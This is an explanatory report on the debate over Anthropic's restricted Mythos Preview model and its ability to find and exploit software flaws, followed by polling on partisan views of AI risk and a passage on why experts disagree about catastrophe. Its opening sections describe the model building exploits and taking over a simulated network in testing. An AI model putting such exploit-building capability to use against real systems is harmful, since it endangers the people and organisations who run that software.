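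Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Mythos was also well ahead on newer, harder tests. If the trend had continued, a leading model would have reached Mythos's level around November 2026, so the restricted release gave defenders only months of advantage.

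The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. But the partners had up to $100 million of free use for searching, so the increase might be due as much to this funding as to the model. Epoch AI thought that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already very good too. Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

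Anthropic's own researchers also emphasised the model's ability to build complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 22 May 2026) says that this ability had worried them most in internal testing and was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The AISLE test that the critics relied on mainly covered finding flaws, where Anthropic's claim of a leap was weakest.

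### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations on phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic had offered Mythos to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. He never received access, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him a report on 6 May.

The model had examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, which they rated low in severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with few errors. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing".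 He saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than the AI tools he had used before.

He added that this was only one program and that Mythos might do much better on others. Other AI tools had already searched curl, leading to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easiest flaws were gone. He also considered all the modern tools, including Mythos, far better at finding flaws than the older software programmers had relied on.

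Security professionals disagreed about what the result meant. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that some attributed it to curl's unusually thorough testing and pointed out that Mozilla had found more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the model's help. Mozilla itself said elite human researchers could have found all of them. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organisations with access to Mythos had told him their results resembled curl's.

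Later events weakened the argument that almost no vulnerabilities were left to find in curl. The next fixes came in a later release, which patched 18 more vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old. People had discovered them in a community effort after the Mythos report (SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Mythos had missed flaws that others found soon afterwards, at least in that one scan. The scan did not test how well the model could exploit a flaw, which was the better-supported half of Anthropic's claim.

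Anthropic later launched a scanning service for open-source projects, and on 5 November it sent curl a list of 45 reported vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg wrote that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned of. He found the reports high in quality but thought they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Yet a researcher at Anthropic had also used the service to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The curl team rated it high in severity, although they thought a successful attack unlikely. Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model the service used, so these results cannot be counted for or against Mythos.

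### The April claim by December 2026

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it found thousands of flaws, but is weaker on whether thousands of them were serious. The company keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. In November the security firm VulnCheck, which was critical of Project Glasswing, counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to developers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Developers had fixed about 4% of the total. If developers accepted one in nine of the remaining reports as vulnerabilities, which was the curl team's rate in November, that would make about 540 vulnerabilities. The true share could be much higher, because curl is better tested than most software and its team had recently raised its standards.

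The small number of fixes is the clearest disappointment, since Anthropic had hoped to give defenders a lasting advantage. Stenberg's experience at curl suggests one reason. The project had received hundreds of AI-assisted reports within a few months, most of them accurate, and its main developers felt "strained, overloaded". From 26 October it asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that more volunteers could help, even though attackers could read the reports too. A model can produce such reports much faster than a small team can check them, and Project Glasswing's free credits paid for the search for vulnerabilities.

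The prediction that these abilities would spread was correct. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%, which means they exploited roughly 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

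On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

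Both sides can find support in this. Anthropic had warned that AI would make attacks more frequent, and it did. Fort had argued that cheap open models were already good enough to matter, and attackers used them. But if cheap models can do this much damage, restricting one expensive model could not have prevented it. The restriction could at most delay attacks that required a model like Mythos, and nobody can observe how many of those there would have been. Anthropic had also warned of severe consequences for public safety and national security, but the British agency describes milder effects.

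Several of those involved later changed their statements or practices. AISLE added the results on repaired code to its original post, though Fort kept his conclusion that a good system matters more than the model. In April Sacks had granted only that the threat might be real, but by June he was calling the release of Fable 5 reckless. Stenberg's position changed little after May, and his later posts still described the flaws AI found as real but mostly minor. Anthropic changed its practice most. In April it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards. By October it was offering Mythos 5.1 and other models with weaker blocks on hacking to security professionals who qualified under a programme with three levels of access.

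### The GPT-2 precedent

One sceptical reader, commenting on Schneier and Lie's essay, called the claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release "pure marketing hype" and compared it to OpenAI's claims about GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI said that GPT-2 could write convincing paragraphs and that only a small version would be published at first, because people might use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had published their own copy, without any obvious harm.

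The comparison is fair as evidence about the people, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI in 2019. Both companies did also get a great deal of attention by withholding a product.

But OpenAI's warning was mainly about what people would do with GPT-2, while Anthropic's was mainly about what Mythos could do. Samples showed that GPT-2 wrote fluent text, but no laboratory test could show whether propagandists would find it useful. The AI Security Institute could watch Mythos take over a simulated network. The GPT-2 episode in 2019 might reasonably have made someone doubt Anthropic's announcement on 7 April, but it mattered much less once the institute had published its results.

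## What surveys show about party, ideology and trust

Polls about AI measure at least four things: how worried people are, how far they trust the companies, what they think the companies want, and which rules they would support. A person can fear AI and distrust OpenAI, or think Anthropic's proposals are self-serving and still want strict rules. In the United States, party loyalty strongly affects some of these answers and barely affects others. The simplest measure of this is the partisan gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a given answer. Most of the polls discussed here probably include several hundred supporters of each party, so a gap below about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

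### Concern about AI

When YouGov polled 1,001 American voters in July 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten human existence. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters polled wanted to slow AI development down and only 8% wanted to speed it up.

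*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same agreement in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. "Somewhat risky" is a mild answer, but the parties also agreed on the two strongest answers, which 47% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose.

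It is less clear which risks these people had in mind. Eom and colleagues introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and film recommendations. Pew Research Center asked people in February 2026 what kind of AI first came to mind, and 29% named chatbots while only 8% named robots or science fiction (*Americans and AI Topline*, 2026). A respondent who calls AI very risky may therefore be thinking of fraud or lost jobs, so the parties' agreement in October 2025 is weak evidence that they agreed about superintelligence.

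After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, pollsters asked about extinction directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

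By that time there was also a clear partisan gap. In a poll on 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. A week later, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in that survey held this view. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans answered "too fast".

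If these figures are comparable, the gap grew from 9 points to 22 in four months, entirely because Republicans became less worried. Donald Trump's "hoax" posts appeared between the two polls, so Republicans may have followed him. But the two organisations recruit and interview people differently. Only 2% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's, which suggests that part of the change comes from these differences in method. Polls by one organisation asking the same question before and after Trump's posts would be much better evidence.

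The gap between the parties showed no sign of growing before the autumn. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026, then interviewed mostly the same people in June and July. According to its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Democrats who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 45% to 41%, and the share of Republicans from 38% to 36%. The second wave included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so the remaining 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points.

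In a poll that began in late May, YouGov (2026) found that 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 28% for the worse, while Democrats were more likely to expect harm than benefit. A Republican could therefore agree with a Democrat that AI was risky and still be more eager to see it developed.

Other characteristics sometimes predict concern much better than party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. That gap is five times as large as the partisan one. Using AI might reassure people, or people who dislike it might avoid it. Age also mattered in the Wisconsin survey, where 57% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the two strongest answers about risk to society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

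### Safety against competition with China

People who accept David Sacks's argument about China may oppose slowing down even if they believe the warnings. Pollsters who ask only whether AI should slow down cannot tell these people apart from those who think the danger is small.

*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether people prioritised safety or innovation in AI, without mentioning China. In that poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety. Republicans can still favour caution when a question mentions China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which about eight in ten voters, including majorities in every group, chose careful development to manage the risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

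Unlike Fox's respondents, those in the Politico poll had to consider what they would do if caution meant losing ground. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard notes that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead. Many of those who wanted to keep the lead must also have believed the danger was real, since 63% of the whole sample did.

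AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, so respondents did not have to choose between them. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to value competition and economic growth highly, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. The parties therefore seem to agree on controlling AI but differ on what they would give up for it.

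In Annenberg's spring survey, only 4% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought AI would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China", while 40% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats expected a negative effect. About three in ten people in each party were unsure. The question is ambiguous, because a negative effect could mean that the U.S. falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Still, these answers are surprising if Republicans want rapid AI development mainly because they are confident that the U.S. will win.

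### Trust in the companies and in the government

Republicans and Democrats distrusted AI companies about equally in 2024, when 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, widening the gap from one point to 12, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

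The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, shows a similar change for OpenAI. Its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so the match with Pew's 12 is a coincidence, but both measures moved in the same direction. Axios also reported widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X.

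Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. The small gap is odd given Anthropic's quarrels with the White House and Trump's description of it as "radical left" in February. Republicans may have been warming to AI companies in general but cooling towards Anthropic, so that the two effects cancelled out. Many people may also have had no firm opinion of the company. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that only 51% of adults had heard of Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT.

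Confidence in the government to regulate AI depends much more on who is in power. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, when Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. This was part of a broader shift unrelated to AI. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% over the same two years, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

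General trust therefore went from a 46-point Democratic lead to an 8-point Republican one, a swing of 54 points, compared with 29 points on AI regulation. Party seems to have affected opinions about AI regulation in the same way as opinions about government in general, but only about half as strongly. This ratio is rough because the questions differ.

In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately. Only 20% of Democrats thought it would, compared with 52% of Republicans. This 32-point gap is one of the largest in any of these polls, but it mainly reflects judgements about the Trump administration. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes Republicans as divided.

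In June, less than a week after the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

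According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic, and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Among respondents who chose one or the other, about 81% of Republicans chose the government, compared with 68% of all adults. Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, even though Trump led it and 74% of Democrats had told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI. They may have considered the government unreliable but Anthropic even less reliable.

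Verasight's question came closest of all these to asking people to judge a particular safety claim, because the government and Anthropic were openly disagreeing about one model. The most common answer was that people did not know enough. Despite intense political commentary, most adults apparently had not followed the dispute closely enough to take a side.

### What people think the companies want

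Verasight also asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Only 9% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure. Almost two-thirds of those with an opinion thus suspected something like regulatory capture.

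The question was about proposals for regulation, not warnings. Someone who shares Bernie Sanders's view could believe that AI is dangerous and still answer that the companies' proposals are self-serving. The 43% is evidence that Sacks's suspicion is widely held, but it does not mean that 43% of Americans think the companies invented the danger.

CBS News asked about motives by party. Its pollsters read out four possible aims and asked whether AI companies were encouraging people to use AI for each of them:

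| Possible aim | Democrats who said yes | Republicans who said yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give themselves more power | 83% | 75% | 8 points |
| To replace human workers | 83% | 71% | 12 points |
| To make tasks easier for people | 65% | 76% | 11 points |
| To advance science and medicine | 70% | 79% | 9 points |

Democrats were slightly more inclined to see bad motives and Republicans good ones, but large majorities in both parties saw both kinds. 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans thought the companies wanted power, and 70% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans thought they wanted to advance science. Since the two figures add up to 153% for Democrats and 154% for Republicans, at least 53% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans must have said yes to both. Most Americans in either party evidently don't think one motive rules out the other. That is encouraging for the labs, since people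 who see that an executive wants investors may also accept that the executive is sincere.

Political ideology divided CBS's respondents slightly more than party did. Liberals and conservatives were 11 points apart on whether the companies wanted power, while Democrats and Republicans were 8 points apart. The gap on whether government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI was 34 points by ideology and 32 by party, and the gap on whether AI would reduce the number of jobs was 22 by ideology and 18 by party. The differences between these gaps are too small to show that ideology matters more, and ideology and party overlap too much for a simple comparison to separate their effects.

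Distrust of AI companies' leaders is also widespread. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Most of the people who hear a warning or reassurance from one of these executives are therefore suspicious of it, whatever their politics.

### Which rules people support

Partisan gaps on policy range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, depending on how the pollster asks. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. Support was 91% and 87% for independent review of those systems, and 83% and 80% for letting the government block systems found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought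 the government should have the final say.

In June and July, Annenberg asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI. "Too little" was the answer of 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Given the number of respondents in each party, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain it.

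The two results are compatible. A Republican who likes Trump may support independent testing but hesitate to say that Trump's government has done too little. Verasight described particular measures without asking anyone to judge the administration, whereas answering Annenberg's question about regulation also meant judging the people in office. In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI in general, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). The 5-point gap may be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a strong Republican objection to regulation itself.

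Republican opinion was also moving towards more regulation before the autumn. In the spring survey, covered in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The rise to 58% by the summer is small enough to be chance. But over the same months, Republican opposition to data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54%, despite Trump's support for building them, and Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%.

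High support for a safeguard may overstate how much people want it. Independent testing sounds sensible, and Verasight's question mentioned no drawbacks, so it was easy to agree. Quinnipiac's question did mention one, and 86% of adults still supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When asked how fast American companies should go, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Slower progress is still a vague drawback, though, and the Politico poll suggests that support would be weaker if people expected China to take the lead.

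In the Wisconsin survey, 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for AI research, and 57% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans supported industry funding. Democrats were thus at least as willing as Republicans to have researchers develop AI, though they later became more worried about the pace of its development.

### Naming Bernie Sanders

Verasight's June survey asked about a proposal by Sanders to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight randomly selected some respondents to see a version that named him. Among Republicans, 48% of those who saw his name supported the proposal, compared with 59% of those who did not.

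Because chance decided who saw which version, Republicans in the two groups should have been alike apart from sampling error. To estimate that error, suppose a third of the 1,690 respondents were Republicans, which would put about 280 in each group. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 280 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 280) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points.

Verasight weighted its answers to match the population, which increases the uncertainty. Its stated margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample implies that the 8-point margin should be nearer 10. Sanders's name therefore lowered Republican support for the proposal by between 1 and 21 points. The effect is probably real, but a repeat of the survey could easily find an effect half as large.

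Among all adults, support fell from 69% to 64%, which could just about be due to chance. If Republicans were a third of the sample, their 11-point fall accounts for nearly 4 of the 5 points, so naming the politician hardly changed support among everyone else. For most Republicans, the politician's name mattered less than their opinion of the plan. Nearly half of them still supported putting half of every AI company into public ownership when they knew a democratic socialist had proposed it.

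The test concerned a policy rather than a warning. Republicans who saw Sanders's name could reasonably take it as information about the plan, such as who might run the fund and what Sanders would want next. A name is weaker evidence of whether a model can break into power grids, so people might react less to a name attached to a warning. They might also react more, since most people can form their own view of who should own a company but cannot check a claim about an unreleased model.

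A test of warnings would also need more than one kind of speaker. Sanders is a politician whom most Republicans already oppose, whereas safety claims usually come from a company that half the country barely knows. Researchers could have an Anthropic executive, an independent evaluator and a Trump official give the same warning to separate groups, to see whether people reacted to party, commercial interest or expertise.

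### Seven countries

There is less evidence from outside the United States, but it suggests that political ideology has little effect on what people want from AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They first asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Average support was well above the midpoint in every country. Support was higher among people who thought AI risky or knew more about it, but it did not differ significantly by position on the left–right scale or trust in government.

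Trust in technology companies made no significant difference either. This fits better with the idea that people want regulation because they think AI is dangerous, whoever builds it, than with the idea that distrust of the companies is the main reason.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose the proposal they preferred from pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected the choice.

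Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, but those effects were about a quarter as large. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. American and British respondents preferred government authority to self-regulation, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation.

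These findings are compatible with the American polls. "Left" and "right" mean different things in Germany, India and China, so combining the countries could hide opposite effects. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured ideology rather than party, and the largest American gaps concern the party in power. Their proposals were hypothetical and named no politician, like the Verasight questions on which Democrats and Republicans almost agreed. They ran their survey in December 2025, before the American gap on the pace of AI reached 22 points.

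Social position mattered more than ideology in the experiment. People with high incomes, university-level education and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did. They also preferred government authority to company authority more strongly than others did. Such people are more likely to advise ministers or run companies, so their debates may sound more favourable to innovation than the public is.

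### How well party predicts an answer

Most Democrats and most Republicans can give the same answer to a question even when the gap between the parties is large. On whether AI is developing too fast, the gap is 22 points, but majorities of both parties say yes. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time. Knowing each person's party would not improve the guesses, because "yes" would still be the best guess for members of either party.

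| Answer | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Extra correct guesses from knowing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 0 points |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 0 points |
| AI companies want more power | CBS News, May 2026 | 83% | 75% | 0 points |
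| The government should be able to block risky AI | Verasight, June 2026 | 83% | 80% | 0 points |
| Government policy will ensure appropriate use | CBS News, May 2026 | 20% | 52% | 2 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 3 points |
| Kamala Harris would regulate AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring 2026 | 73% | 8% | 23 points |
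| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 86% | 18% | 32 points |

Party predicts people's answers well only when the question names a politician. It says little about whether someone thinks AI is risky, suspects the companies' motives or wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. It is a somewhat better predictor of how serious people think the risks are. In September 2026, a slight majority of Democrats considered them very serious, while most Republicans did not, so the parties may have begun to differ over how urgent the danger is.

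Politicians seem more divided than voters. Most members of Congress who called for urgent action after Coxon's resignation were Democrats, yet majorities of both parties' supporters thought AI was moving too fast. One reason may be that voters have not yet had clear signals from their leaders. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were unsure. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one.

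Annenberg compared AI with older political disputes. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, while 6% or 7% thought so about immigration. The gap between the parties on whether Harris would have done better was 65 points for AI and about 75 for immigration, inflation and the economy. If Republican and Democratic leaders take opposite sides on AI as consistently as they do on immigration, party could become a better predictor of how dangerous their voters think AI is.

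## What divides the experts

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero (both quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). With experts this far apart, people of almost any political position can find a qualified person who agrees with them. The experts may disagree because of their politics or their employers' interests, but they may also know different things or have different ideas of what AI is.

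### Experts' politics

At least one study has examined whether political ideology helps to explain how AI researchers see the technology's risks and benefits. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, and also considered their deference to scientific authority and their news consumption. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, 21% were positive and 10% were sceptical. The summary does not report whether ideology predicted these views. Bao's earlier dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered scientists' values and their opinions on regulation.

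Even a strong link between people's politics and their general view of AI's risks and benefits would leave much unexplained, because that view is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. Nobody appears to have compared AI researchers' politics with such estimates, or with how much they believe a particular lab, so the evidence on those questions is indirect. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in 92 countries, and only a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, so American party loyalty is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement among the rest.

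Social scientists have measured the influence of politics more directly in research on immigration. About 70 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then analysed the same data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. George Borjas and Nate Breznau found that teams in favour of immigration tended to report more positive effects on support than teams against it, largely because they had set up their analyses differently. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no shared data and even more choices to make, so their politics could have more influence. But it could also have less, because political parties have only begun to divide over AI, while immigration has divided them for decades.

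### Why surveys of researchers seem to conflict

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% gave this at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which, as Scott Alexander pointed out, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

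In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, and only 3.4% of the answers to this question concerned existential risk. More respondents named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

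The two results are compatible, because a researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% but worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also leaves out answers that O'Donovan and colleagues classified as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) or disempowerment (1.0%). All five categories together make up at most 12% of answers, since some answers may have been counted in more than one. Combining malicious use with misuse would also create a larger category, so the ranking depends heavily on how the researchers drew the categories.

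Each team asked a question that suited its own concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the AI Impacts surveys to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the 2023 survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace told critics that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the method's robustness. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology as social activities, present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to "long-term, speculative risks".

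Both teams also depended on volunteers. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from only 4.3% of those invited. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, but such checks cannot easily detect people who don't respond because they dislike the questions.

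The 272 experts studied in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) do not divide neatly into people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms. Participants chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the period from 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If participants had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each area.

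Researchers who disagree about the main danger of AI can still agree that its development should slow down. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

### Employers and money

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4% of university researchers) and less likely to name the environment (0% against 2%). But their employers' interests had little effect on their opinions about training data, where a lot of money is at stake. Among company researchers, 43% thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training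 on their work, compared with 47% of university researchers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier-lab researchers about explosive growth from self-improving AI. Lab researchers may have better evidence, since they see models before the public does. But labs also attract people who already expect rapid progress, and many employees own shares that would gain value if it came.

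In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher traces his colleagues' dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. He adds that AI can already do so much that worrying about it no longer requires much speculation.

Owning shares gives people a clearer reason to believe AI will be powerful than to believe it will be safe. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that executives as well as employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development. A wish for quick profits does not easily explain this, although a slowdown that applied to every lab might cost each one little.

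People who study catastrophic risk have a financial interest too, because their grants and jobs depend on donors who take the danger seriously. The ERA Fellowship, a Cambridge programme for AI safety researchers, paid for Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. On the sceptical side, LeCun has a start-up that competes with companies building language models, and other critics sell books and newsletters. Nearly all AI researchers also earn their living from the field. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 9% of AI researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey. The researchers may know more about the benefits, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their own work.

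Since almost every expert has some stake in the debate, it would be more useful to follow the same people as they change jobs. If researchers became less worried after joining a lab and more worried after leaving, that would suggest employers influence their views. If their views stayed the same, any differences between workplaces would more likely be due to who chooses to work there.

### Knowledge of safety research

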